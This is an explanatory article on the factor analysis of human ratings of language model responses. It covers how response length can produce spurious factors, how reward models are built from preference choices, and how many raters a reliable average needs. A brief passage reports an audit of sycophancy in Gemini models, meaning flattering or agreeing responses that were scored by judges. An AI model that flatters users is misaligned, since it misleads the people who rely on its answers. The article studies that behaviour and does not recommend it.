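# Latent dimensions of human ratings of language model responses, and the confounding effect of length

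## How ratings of responses become dimensions

When people score language model responses to prompts on many qualities, such as friendliness, thoroughness and honesty, the scores usually rise and fall together to some degree. Factor analysis, a statistical method that Charles Spearman first devised for scores on mental tests, accounts for this pattern with a small number of unobserved variables, called factors or latent dimensions. Researchers interpret these dimensions as the underlying judgements behind the scores.

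Developers train language models on human judgements, so it matters what those judgements consist of. A factor named for a psychological quality can result from something as simple as response length. If people find longer responses both kinder and more thorough, length alone will make the two scales correlate. Length is then a confound, a variable that affects two or more measures and so makes them correlate without any shared psychological dimension.

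### One prompt, two responses, six scales

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models with human judgements, gives two responses to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The first tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The second calls the situation stressful and the reaction normal, then suggests practising once, choosing one or two points to get across, and resting. The practical advice is much the same, but the second response is kinder and, at 48 words, twice as long.

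Suppose three people rate both responses on six scales. Each scale is a question that the rater answers with a number from 1 to 7. The figures below are invented, and tidier than real ones would be.

| Response | Rater | Friendly | Caring | Well-meaning | Capable | Effective | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Blunt | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Blunt | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
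| Warm | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Warm | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Warm | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| *Blunt, average* | | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| *Warm, average* | | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

A real study has hundreds of responses, but its ratings still form a three-way block of responses, raters and scales. Factor analysis needs a flat table, so researchers have to flatten the block first, and how they do it changes what the factors describe. We start by averaging across raters, which gives a table with one row for each response and one column for each scale.

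### The factor model

Let x be the list of a response's six average scores, after the researcher has standardised each scale to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across responses. The factor model is

x = Λf + e

Here f is a short list of the response's positions on the factors, Λ (lambda) is a table of numbers with a row for each scale and a column for each factor, and e is the part of each score that the factors don't account for. *Assessing educational poverty*, which applies the model to social statistics, describes it as a kind of regression with the observed indicators as the dependent variables and the factors as the independent ones. Unlike in an ordinary regression, the independent variables are not observed.

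The entries of Λ are the loadings, which measure how strongly each scale depends on each factor. When the factors are uncorrelated and the scores are standardised, a loading equals the correlation between the scale and the factor. For example, if "friendly" loads 0.8 on one such factor and 0.2 on another, the two factors together explain 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 of the variance in "friendly". This share is called the communality. The remaining 0.32 is variance specific to "friendly", including measurement error.

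Since the model assumes that the leftovers in e are uncorrelated with one another and with the factors, any correlation between two scales has to come through the factors. If "caring" has the same loadings as "friendly", 0.8 and 0.2, the two should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If "capable" has loadings of 0.2 and 0.8, its correlation with "friendly" should be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. To fit the model, the software works in reverse, starting from the 15 correlations among six scales and searching for loadings that reproduce them as closely as possible. The search doesn't restrict factors to psychological causes, so any common cause that affects several scales, including length, will appear as a factor.

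Many different tables of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well. If the two axes in the example are rotated by 45 degrees, "friendly" loads 0.71 and 0.42, "capable" loads 0.71 and −0.42, and the correlation between them is still 0.32, to within rounding. But the factors, which looked like friendliness and capability before the rotation, now look like a general "good response" factor and a contrast between friendly responses and capable ones.

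Choosing among such equivalent solutions is called rotation. The rotation is usually chosen to approximate simple structure, in which each scale loads highly on one factor and close to zero on the rest. Varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated. Oblimin and promax let them correlate, so a loading is a regression weight rather than the correlation between a scale and a factor.

These choices can change a study's conclusion. Research on first impressions of faces uses the same method, and one well-known model in that field has two dimensions: valence (how positive an impression is) and dominance. *To which world regions does the valence–dominance model of social perception apply?* (Jones, DeBruine and colleagues, 2021) repeated the original study with 11,570 participants in 41 countries. The model held across all 11 world regions under the original analysis, which forces the dimensions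 to be uncorrelated. It held up much less well, and regional differences appeared, when the analysis used other extraction methods and allowed the dimensions to correlate.

### How many factors, and are they the same ones?

A researcher must also decide how many factors to keep. Any table of correlations breaks down into as many components as there are scales. Each component has an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance it accounts for, measured so that a single scale has a variance of 1. Under an old rule of thumb, the Kaiser criterion, the researcher keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. But random numbers also yield some eigenvalues above 1. In parallel analysis, the researcher therefore generates many random datasets of the same size as the real one, records their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than chance alone tends to produce.

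*Translation, Content Validity, and Psychometric Evaluation of the Personality Inventory for DSM-5* tested an Arabic version of a short personality questionnaire and found a borderline fifth factor. Its eigenvalue was 1.09, high enough to meet the Kaiser criterion. But the 95th percentile for a fifth eigenvalue in 1,000 random datasets was 1.33, so parallel analysis kept only four factors. The researchers still extracted five because the questionnaire was based on a five-factor theory. *Algorithmic jingle jungle*, a comparison of factor analysis software, recommends using several criteria together, and agreement among them is reassuring. In *Four dimensions characterize attributions from faces* (Lin, Keles and Adolphs, 2021), people rated 100 photographs of faces on 100 trait words, and four of the five criteria used pointed to four factors. Those four explained 85 per cent of the variance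 the scales shared, and a fifth would have raised this only to 87 per cent.

The analysis described so far is exploratory factor analysis, in which every scale may load on every factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher starts with a hypothesis about the number of factors and which scales belong to each, usually sets the other loadings to zero, and then checks how far the model's predicted correlations are from the observed ones. Testing a structure on the same data it was derived from would be circular, so *Exploring the factor structure of the Health of the Nation Outcomes Scale*, a study of psychiatric patients, split its sample at random and used one part for exploratory analysis and the other for confirmatory analysis.

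Principal component analysis looks similar and is often used in place of factor analysis, but it has no term e. A component is a weighted sum of the observed scores, chosen to capture as much of their variance as possible, including noise and variance specific to a single scale. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* describes component analysis as a descriptive reduction technique and factor analysis as a measurement model, and notes that their results are often alike in practice. Lin and colleagues found the same four dimensions with both.

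To find out whether two studies have found the same factor, researchers often compare the loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient. If the same scales load λ₁, λ₂ and so on in one study and μ₁, μ₂ and so on in the other, the coefficient is

φ = Σ λⱼμⱼ / √(Σ λⱼ² × Σ μⱼ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ, measures how similar the loadings of two factors are and runs from −1 to 1. By a common convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 mean fair similarity, and from 0.95 upwards the factors count as the same. But φ can be high just because the loadings share a sign, which matters for ratings of quality, where nearly all loadings tend to be positive. If four scales load 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 in one study and 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 in another, φ is still 0.80, even though the pattern has reversed. A high φ between two general quality factors is therefore weaker evidence that they match than it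 seems.

### Averages, raw scores and the halo effect

In the invented data, the two responses tie on "capable", with an average of 5 each, while the warm one leads on "friendly" by 3 points. The averages therefore give no evidence that the friendlier response is more capable. But if the six rows of raw scores are treated as separate observations, "friendly" and "capable" correlate at about 0.48. That correlation comes entirely from the raters, because rater 2 scores everything a point higher than rater 1, and rater 3 scores everything a point lower.

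A formula separates the sources. The score that rater r gives response i on scale s is

x = mₛ + aᵢₛ + bᵣₛ + cᵢᵣₛ

where m is the average level of the scale, a is what raters in general see in the response, b is the rater's habit of scoring high or low on that scale, and c is that rater's particular reaction to that response, along with noise. Factors in a make up the response-level structure, and they describe how responses differ from one another. Factors in b and c make up the rater-level structure, which describes how raters differ from one another when they rate the same responses. An analysis of raw scores blends the two.

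Averaging over raters before computing correlations removes most of the blend. When the same people rate every response, b adds the same constant to every average and drops out of the correlations. When each response has its own set of raters, averaging divides the variances of both b and c by the number of raters. The number of raters needed depends on how reliable the scores must be, where reliability is the share of the variance in a score that would recur with a new sample of raters.

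Psychologists who study how people judge one another have terms for rater-level and response-level structure, but the terms are easy to mix up. In *Validating a brief measure of four facets of social evaluation*, Koch, Smith and colleagues (2024) call the person who rates the perceiver and whatever they rate the target. A target-centred analysis takes one target and many perceivers, and tests whether perceivers who find the target friendlier than others do also find it more moral. This is rater-level structure. A perceiver-centred analysis takes one perceiver and many targets, and tests whether the targets that this person finds friendlier are also the ones they find more moral. Despite its name, this analysis is about differences between targets, and it corresponds to response-level structure once many raters' scores are averaged. Koch and colleagues note that the relation between two dimensions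 can change in size, and even in sign, depending on whether researchers average the ratings.

An alternative to averaging is to model both levels at once. Koch and colleagues did this with ratings from 3,934 people, who each rated 20 groups in American society, such as students or Christians. One level of their model used several factors to describe how each rater's scores differed between groups. The other used one general factor to describe how raters differed in their average scores. The general factor was meant to capture a tendency to give every group high marks on every item, whether from a habit of agreeing, a wish to please or a favorable view of people in general.

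Such generosity across all scales is closely related to the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression pulls their ratings on separate scales together. A reader who likes a response may rate it higher for accuracy without checking anything. The effect can also mislead researchers. Scores on the five broad personality traits correlate with one another, and some psychologists took this as evidence of a general factor of good personality. The psychology blog Replication Index, whose author had argued in print for a halo explanation, points out that the general factor appears in people's descriptions of themselves but not in how others describe them. In its analysis of a 100-item questionnaire, each trait score loaded between 0.75 and 0.88 on its own factor and about 0.4, ignoring sign, on a separate factor for evaluative bias. Two loadings of 0.4 imply a correlation of 0.16, so halo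 alone accounts for much of the observed correlations between trait scores, which ranged from 0.11 to 0.27 in size.

Averaging across raters weakens a halo that belongs to one rater, because other raters' overall impressions will differ, but it does not weaken a halo that all the raters share. The third study in Koch and colleagues rules out individual halos as the reason items correlate. In it, 985 people each rated 100 photographs from a pool of 1,000 strangers on a single item, such as "friendly" or "skilled", so no one's answer on one item could influence their answer on another. The averages for different items still correlated, so something in the photographs, or in how people in general react to them, must have linked the items. That something might still be a shared impression of "nice person" that affects the answers to every question.

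Averaging ratings across people could also create a structure that no individual's ratings show. To check this, Lin and colleagues had people rate all 100 faces on all 100 words, which took each person about ten hours. For the 86 participants with complete data, the similarity between their own table of correlations among the words and the averaged table ranged from 0.14 to 0.85, with a mean of 0.56. One person's ratings most often produced four dimensions. People who answered more consistently when they rated the same faces twice came closer to the average pattern, which suggests that much of the variation was noise.

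### The scales set the limit

Factor analysis can only find dimensions among the questions that raters were asked, and the number of questions also limits how many dimensions it can find. Five scales have ten correlations among them. Fitting two factors uses nine of these to fix the loadings, which leaves one to test the model, but three factors would need twelve. An exploratory analysis of five scales can therefore support at most two factors, however many dimensions the raters had in mind.

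The choice of rating words affects the dimensions as much as the number of words does. Lin and colleagues found four factors in ratings of faces on 100 words. When they kept only the 13 words closest to those behind the valence and dominance model, the same faces gave two factors, valence and dominance. With 13 words matched to a rival three-dimensional model, they gave three. In the two-factor result, "sociable" loaded 0.89 and "responsible" 0.82 on valence, so words about being pleasant and words about being capable had merged into one broad judgement of good and bad.

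Near-synonyms cause the opposite problem. If a survey asks how friendly, kind, warm and pleasant a response is, and adds one question about accuracy, the first four answers will correlate because the words mean almost the same thing. They will produce a strong factor that results from the choice of questions. Accuracy has no similar question to correlate with, so it ends up in e and doesn't appear as a factor, even if readers care about it most.

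Lin and colleagues began with 482 adjectives and used a neural network trained on word meanings to reduce the number of synonyms. They later ran a factor analysis on the similarities in meaning among the final words, without using any faces. It gave five dimensions or 13 to 14, depending on the criterion, and none resembled the four from the face ratings. Another approach is to let people describe faces in their own words. *Decoding the language of first impressions* compares a model of face impressions built from free descriptions with one built from averaged ratings on 15 fixed traits.

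### Warmth, competence and the naming of factors

The software returns columns of loadings without names. A researcher names each column by interpreting the scales that load highly on it. Lin and colleagues called their first factor warmth. In their data, it correlated with valence at only 0.41, although the two concepts seem similar, and at 0.09 when they computed both with principal components. Their competence factor had almost no correlation with dominance.

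The names people most often reach for when labeling the dimensions of language model response ratings are warmth and competence, which come from social psychology. According to Koch and colleagues, decades of research have converged on two dimensions along which people judge each other. The first is a person's prospects of getting along with others, and the second is their prospects of getting ahead in performing tasks. Different schools call these communion and agency, or warmth and competence. For a response, warmth is the degree to which readers see it as friendly, caring and well-intentioned, and competence is the degree to which they see it as capable and effective. Both are perceptions, so a response can seem highly competent and still have its facts wrong.

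Koch and colleagues split the first dimension into friendliness ("warm", "friendly") and morality ("honest", "sincere"), and the second into ability ("capable", "skilled") and assertiveness ("confident", "determined"). The first split complicates ratings of language models, since a gushing response may score high on friendliness but low on sincerity, and would count as warm in a study that measured only friendliness.

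Their confirmatory analyses favoured four facets over two broad dimensions. On ratings of how most Americans see the 20 groups, the misfit statistic was 1,042 for four facets and 4,077 for two dimensions, although the two-dimension model had only five fewer free parameters. But such a result is hard to avoid when each facet is measured with two near-synonyms. Ratings of "honest" will correlate more closely with ratings of "sincere" than with ratings of "friendly", whatever people's impressions are like, so model fit cannot show whether a facet is a distinct part of perception or just two words with the same meaning.

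Evidence from outside the questionnaire can help test whether a factor's name fits. Koch and colleagues asked people to imagine economic games with various partners. In one, the player could let the partner secretly report the outcome of a die roll, which gave the partner a chance to lie on the player's behalf. In another, the player could stake money on the partner solving a puzzle. Of the four facets measured, perceived friendliness best predicted trusting the partner with the die roll, ability best predicted betting on the puzzle, morality best predicted taking the partner's advice, and assertiveness best predicted betting on the partner's appetite for risk. Each result held in at least one of two studies, though the choices were stated intentions in hypothetical games, not observed behaviour. Still, these predictions support the four names better than loadings alone would. A similar test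 for a factor in ratings of responses would change a response's tone while holding its content and length fixed, and check whether its score on the factor changes.

### One choice instead of six scores

Most human judgements used to train language models are much simpler than those in the table above. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use a collection of these judgements, called a preference dataset, to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good people would find the response. Most reward models return a single number, though some return a score for each of several attributes.

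The link from choices to scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that the probability of a judge preferring item i to item j is

P(i > j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item with three times the strength of another should win three times out of four. If each strength is written as p = eʳ, where r can be any number, the formula becomes

P(i > j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

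and r is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Only differences count. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero and a reward of 2 does not mean "good".

To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model and attach a small final layer that outputs one number, the response's score. For each pair in the dataset, they compute the probability that the formula assigns to the person's actual choice, and they adjust the model to reduce the negative logarithm of that probability, called the loss. The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so training raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's. With an ordinary preference dataset,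 the loss does not take into account why the person chose that response.

In the invented data, all three raters would presumably pick the warm response. That choice is one bit of information. The ratings also show that the warm response won by 4 points on caring, 3 on friendliness and 1 on effectiveness, and that the two responses tied on capability, with neither rated poor. A choice can't show whether either response was poor because, as Lambert points out, the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternative. Some datasets do record how strongly a person prefers one response, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers usually reduce this to chosen and rejected before training. Meta used the size of the gap for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

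Collecting more choices does not by itself recover the dimensions. Suppose people judge responses by a weighted sum of two factors, warmth and competence, r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂. One response is a point warmer than a rival and equally competent, and another is a point more competent than the same rival and equally warm. If the two weights are equal, both responses beat the rival equally often, and a reward model trained on the choices gives them the same score. Lambert describes this as compressing a reward landscape of many dimensions into a single scalar. Ratings can always be converted into choices, for example by pairing the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one, but converting choices back into ratings requires that someone has also measured the attributes of each response.

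The one advantage of choices is that they cancel a rater's habit of scoring high or low, the b in the earlier formula, without any averaging. Raters 2 and 3, for example, differ by two points on every scale but agree when they have to choose. Choices still reflect any taste that raters share, so if most raters lean towards the longer of two responses, the reward will rise with length. We cannot tell from the choices alone whether they liked the extra words or the kindness that came with them.

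## How response length can create a factor

Ratings on several scales carry more information than a single choice, but length can distort them too. If length drives ratings of how caring, thorough and thoughtful a response is, a researcher who looks only at the scale names might label the resulting factor "consideration for the user". The worked example below uses invented numbers to show how this happens and why removing length from the ratings doesn't establish what the factor measured.

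### A factor that is only length

Let L be the standardised length of a response. The three ratings, averaged over raters and also standardised, are

caring = 0.6L + e₁

thorough = 0.7L + e₂

thoughtful = 0.8L + e₃

The leftovers e₁, e₂ and e₃ are uncorrelated with length and with one another, so the correlation between two ratings is the product of their coefficients. "Caring" and "thorough" correlate at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, "caring" and "thoughtful" at 0.48, and "thorough" and "thoughtful" at 0.56.

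These equations are the factor model with L in place of f. The software has no data on length, so it estimates the loadings from the three correlations alone. The squared loading of "caring" is 0.42 × 0.48 / 0.56 = 0.36, so its loading is 0.6. The other two loadings are 0.7 and 0.8. The one-factor model fits exactly, with length as the factor.

An exact fit means little here, because three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings. But adding a fourth scale would not expose the problem. If length also drives "detailed" with a coefficient of 0.5, the new correlations are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and one factor still reproduces all six correlations exactly.

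To expose it, the researcher has to bring in the length of each response. Partialling out length means predicting each rating from length with a linear regression, subtracting the prediction, and correlating what remains. The result is a partial correlation. For two ratings x and y and a third variable z, it is

r(x, y | z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) × r(y, z)] / √([1 − r(x, z)²] × [1 − r(y, z)²])

The numerator subtracts the correlation that z alone would produce. The denominator rescales the result, because removing z reduces the variance of both ratings. For "caring" and "thorough", the numerator is 0.42 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0. It is also zero for the other two pairs, so no factor remains.

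### The same ratings with the causes reversed

Now suppose readers ignore length and react to how much useful information a response contains. The amount of information affects the three ratings with the same coefficients, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so the ratings correlate with each other as before. But giving more information takes more words, and here length correlates at 0.9 with the amount of information. Length therefore correlates at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 with "caring", 0.63 with "thorough" and 0.72 with "thoughtful", even though no reader reacted to it.

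For "caring" and "thorough", the formula gives (0.42 − 0.54 × 0.63) / √(0.708 × 0.603), or about 0.12.

| Pair of ratings | Before adjustment | After, if length drives the ratings | After, if content drives the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring and thorough | 0.42 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Caring and thoughtful | 0.48 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Thorough and thoughtful | 0.56 | 0 | 0.20 |

In the content version, length has no effect on the ratings, yet adjusting for it lowers the loadings from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to about 0.31, 0.39 and 0.50. The adjustment removes most of the content effect because length is such a good proxy for content. A researcher who saw the drop could easily conclude, wrongly, that the factor was mostly an artefact of length. If length and content had a correlation of 0.5, the adjusted correlations would be much higher, at 0.35, 0.41 and 0.49.

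Checking whether the ratings still correlate after controlling for length cannot establish whether length is a confound either. Suppose length affects readers directly, with coefficients of 0.54, 0.63 and 0.72, while a separate quality unrelated to length, perhaps real kindness, adds effects of 0.26, 0.31 and 0.35. To within rounding, this produces the same correlations among the ratings, and the same correlations with length, as the content version. But length's direct effects produce most of the correlation among the ratings here, and none of it in the content version. Collecting more responses would not distinguish the two cases, because it would only estimate the same six correlations more precisely.

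Adjusting for length therefore doesn't show whether length is a confound or a by-product of good content. Medical statisticians have met the same problem. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* treats all three as cases where the association between two variables changes when a third is held constant. In a reply, *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, Arah (2008) argued that whether to adjust is a causal question that statistical criteria cannot answer.

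Researchers who study essay marking also disagree about whether length is part of good writing or a source of bias. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, reanalysed a large set of essays scored by highly trained raters and found an effect of length on scores beyond that of the writers' language proficiency. This effect could come from bias or from the extra ideas and examples that some writers fit into a longer essay.

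If someone has measured the content, they can also partial out content instead of length. In the content version, this brings the correlation between length and "caring" to zero (0.54 − 0.9 × 0.6). If length were the real driver, 0.31 would remain. *The First Token Knows* (2026) reports a check of this kind on a measure of how confident a language model is in a short factual answer. Wrong answers tended to be longer and less confident, so the researchers removed the effect of correctness. On one set of questions, the correlation between confidence and length shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 for a Llama model. On another set, about −0.18 remained. Correctness is easy to record for a factual question, but there is no answer key for how much caring content a response contains, and if content is measured poorly, some of its effect will be attributed to length.

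### Differences between models and between prompts

So far the example has treated all responses as interchangeable, but a real dataset contains responses from several models to many prompts. Suppose two models have equal numbers of responses, and "caring" and "thorough" are uncorrelated within each model. If one model's responses average two within-model standard deviations higher on both scales, the pooled correlation is 0.50. This correlation comes from a single difference between two models, which probably also differ in length, training and much else. Even a thousand responses from each model would not be evidence of how responses vary in general.

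Differences between prompts can also create a factor. A request for a travel plan gets a longer response than a question about a capital city, and raters may find it easier to call a travel plan thoughtful.

Longer answers to the same prompt can score higher even when the model that writes more does not score much higher overall. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Jhen-Ke Lin (2026) had six configurations of two language models answer 24 exam questions and then grade all the answers, mostly against published marking guidance. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 for each of the six judges. But the two models' average scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 of full marks for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.868 for GPT-5.6 Luna, although Sonnet wrote about 520 characters per answer and Luna about 230. Lin attributes the correlation within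 questions to answers that cover more of the marking criteria being both longer and better, which would make length a by-product. The study used no human graders and compared only two models, and a weaker model could have made up for its faults by writing more.

Pooling different kinds of prompts can also hide a relation between length and ratings. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) in Google's Gemini models, found a rank correlation of only 0.178 between length and sycophancy scores across 1,200 responses. The correlation was 0.548 for prompts that appealed to authority, 0.510 for unethical proposals, and −0.163 for prompts that fished for praise. It was negative for the last group because the most sycophantic responses there were short and gushing. The researchers could not tell whether the judges rewarded length or whether longer responses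 contained more flattery, "since praise takes words". The negative correlation is evidence against a bias towards length being the whole explanation, though the judges could still have such a bias alongside other reactions.

The usual precaution is to control for the prompt and the model, either by subtracting the average for each before computing correlations or by including both in a regression. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a reanalysis of people's ratings of chat responses, controls for the prompt, the model and the response's position on the screen in this way. These adjustments also remove real differences between models in the quality being studied, for example when one developer has trained its model to be warmer than the rest.

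### Curved effects and other surface features

Linear regression removes only the part of a rating that rises or falls with length in a straight line. Suppose readers prefer responses of medium length and mark down short and long ones equally. If lengths are spread evenly around the middle, length has zero correlation with both "caring" and "thorough". The formula then subtracts zero, so the correlation between the two ratings remains unchanged, even though length alone produced it. Sorting responses into length bands or adding a squared term works better in this case. The logarithm of length helps with a different curve, where going from 50 words to 100 matters more than going from 1,050 to 1,100.

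The relationship between length and preference can also be non-linear when raters compare responses. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to choose between pairs. The better document was also longer in 99.3 per cent of comparisons, and the lawyers chose it 66.9 per cent of the time. But that share did not rise steadily as the difference in length grew.

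| Difference in length (words) | Lawyers chose the better, usually longer document |
|---|---|
| 3–337 | 64.0% |
| 337–595 | 67.1% |
| 596–961 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 | 65.7% |

Despite this result, length did affect the lawyers' choices, which changed a great deal when the researchers reversed which document was longer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have reacted more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was. An adjustment that assumes a fixed effect per extra word would miss such an effect.

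Longer responses also tend to have more lists and headings, and often more complex sentences, which lower their scores on the usual readability formulas. Suppose readers ignore length but like lists, so that lists affect ratings of "caring" and "thorough" with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.7. If lists correlate at 0.6 with length, partialling out length reduces the correlation between the two ratings from 0.42 to 0.32. A researcher who has controlled for length may then mistake the remaining correlation for a psychological dimension, although it comes entirely from lists.

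A feature can also correlate with ratings mostly because it reflects length. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) relates features of 10,000 prompts to the quality of the responses, as scored by GPT-4. One feature was lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which falls as a text gets longer because words start to repeat. Its correlation with quality was 0.257, but only 0.024 after controlling for prompt length. The same control weakened the correlation for the share of whitespace tokens, which the survey links to numbered steps and code blocks, only from −0.308 to −0.197. These results concern the length of prompts, not responses, but they show why it helps to measure several surface features and to report each one's correlation with and without controlling for the others. When two features almost always occur together,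 though, regression cannot reliably separate their effects.

### What each remedy assumes

Partialling out length is the easiest remedy, since anyone with the texts can count their characters. Some developers similarly remove the effect of length inside a reward model. Partialling out gives the right answer if length is a confound, if its effect has the shape the regression assumes, and if no other surface feature is creating the factor.

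*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) uses partial correlation to check whether length explains the agreement between people and two small language models that run on a local computer. Nine people and both models scored 300 responses from 0 to 100. The people's average scores correlated at 0.159 with length in characters. The scores of one model, LLaMA-3-8B, correlated at 0.091 with length and at 0.275 with the people's scores. Length alone would produce a correlation of only 0.159 × 0.091 = 0.014 between the model's scores and the people's, so adjusting for length lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.265. For the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, the adjustment raised the correlation from 0.340 to 0.364, because that model gave slightly lower scores to longer responses and the product subtracted was therefore negative.

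Length explains very little in these data, but they are an easy case. The responses came from a version of GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. Half of them had no more than 77 characters and the longest had 365, while chat models now often write hundreds of words. Each person also gave a single overall score, so the study had no factors to test. Tiwari describes the adjustment as a robustness check, not a causal analysis.

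Using length-matched pairs avoids the regression and its assumptions about straight lines or curves. The researcher keeps only pairs of responses to the same prompt that have nearly the same length, and checks whether the response people find more caring is also the one they find more thorough. But there must be enough such pairs, and they must resemble the responses left out. Matching also changes the question. In the earlier example of the user panicking about a presentation, the warm response was twice as long as the blunt one because reassurance takes words. A blunt response of the same length would have had room for more advice. If people then rated it as more thorough, matching on length would have created a trade-off between kindness and thoroughness that the original responses did not have.

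Researchers can test the effect of length experimentally by rewriting responses to a fixed length. Because they set the length themselves, the differences in content that accompany length in ordinary responses no longer confound the results. This works only if the rewriting changes nothing else that readers care about, which is hard to achieve because cutting a response usually removes information and padding it can make it tedious. Experiments on warmth have the reverse problem, since they must change a response's tone without changing its length.

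The reversal in *JudgmentBench* shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Yang and colleagues kept each excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, roughly reversing the difference in length. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new target was 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs. They chose the excellent document 43.7 per cent of the time, down from 70.3 per cent before the change.

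The researchers divided the excellent document's original lead between length and everything else by assuming that being longer had helped it exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. Under that assumption, half of the 26.7-point drop, or 13.3 points, is attributed to length. The original lead over an even split was 20.3 points, so about 66 per cent of it is attributed to length and 34 per cent to everything else. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent interval of 6 to 57 per cent for the share not attributed to length. The researchers also warn that it is not an estimate of bias, because a longer legal analysis may contain more that is useful and a newly written document may differ in quality for other reasons.

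An earlier study used a length limit on responses meant to show empathy. Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *EmPO*, trained a language model to write more empathetic replies and compared it with the untrained model, whose replies were more than twice as long. Since people tend to rate longer replies higher, the researchers added a second version of the untrained model with an instruction to write shorter messages and a cap on length. This cut its average reply from 152 characters to 75. Raters with an education in psychology or social work then scored the replies on four scales, which asked whether a reply

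- addressed the speaker's emotions,
- suited the situation,
- sounded natural, and
- made the rater want to continue the conversation.

The researchers compared replies from different sources and reported that only some of these scores tracked length. The untrained model scored higher than its own shortened version on all four scales, by 0.30 to 0.45 standard deviations. This is the fairest comparison, although the shorter replies presumably also contained less. The shortened replies were still somewhat longer than those of people and of a partly trained model, but they scored clearly higher only on suitability to the situation, by 0.41 standard deviations over people and 0.26 over the partly trained model. On the other three scales, the gaps were 0.15 or less. Most of the study's comparisons were no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

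Length could have affected all four scales without producing a factor here. If one of five equally common sources scores half a standard deviation above the others on two scales, that difference adds only about 0.04 to the correlation between those scales. The researchers reported that the four ratings did not correlate.

Researchers can report the factors both before and after adjusting for length without assuming what causes what. If the loadings hardly change, a linear effect of length cannot be the main source of the factor. If they shrink sharply, the cause may be length or content that comes with length. To see which case applies, readers need the loadings from both analyses and the correlation of every scale with length.

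The number of factors alone is not enough to show whether length created a factor. In the worked example where content drives the ratings, partialling out length lowers the largest eigenvalue from 1.98 to 1.32. Random numbers can easily produce an eigenvalue of 1.32 in a sample of a few dozen responses, so parallel analysis could keep one factor before the adjustment and none after it, even though readers were reacting to content.

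## How many raters a stable dimension needs

The worked examples so far treated each response's average rating as exact. In a real study, the average depends partly on who happened to rate the response, and this chance variation can hide a real factor or produce a false one.

### From one rater to a panel

Suppose 20 per cent of the variance in single ratings of "caring" comes from differences between responses that any new group of raters would also notice. The reliability of one rating is then 0.20. Since averaging divides the other 80 per cent by the number of raters, three raters give an average with a reliability of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 / 3) = 0.43. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the result for any number of raters k:

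ρₖ = kρ₁ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ₁]

Here ρ₁ is the reliability of one rating and ρₖ is the reliability of the average of k ratings. Five raters give a reliability of 0.56, 16 give 0.80, and 36 give 0.90. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of AI systems usually use three to five raters.

Some tasks need far fewer raters than others. *PainterBench* (2026), a drawing test for language models, cites a collection of drawings in which one rating of creativity had a reliability of 0.39 and eight raters together reached 0.84. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), one rating of how safe an image looked had a reliability of 0.138, so by the formula 0.80 would take 25 raters. The number can also depend on context. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of semantic judgements,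 estimated that a reliability of 0.90 needs about 14 raters per item out of context and 25 to 29 in context. Because ρ₁ is not known in advance for a new scale, *PainterBench* plans to run a pilot on 30 drawings first and use the result to set the size of the panel.

### Lost factors and false ones

Noise in two scales weakens the correlation between their averages. If the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other, then

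observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

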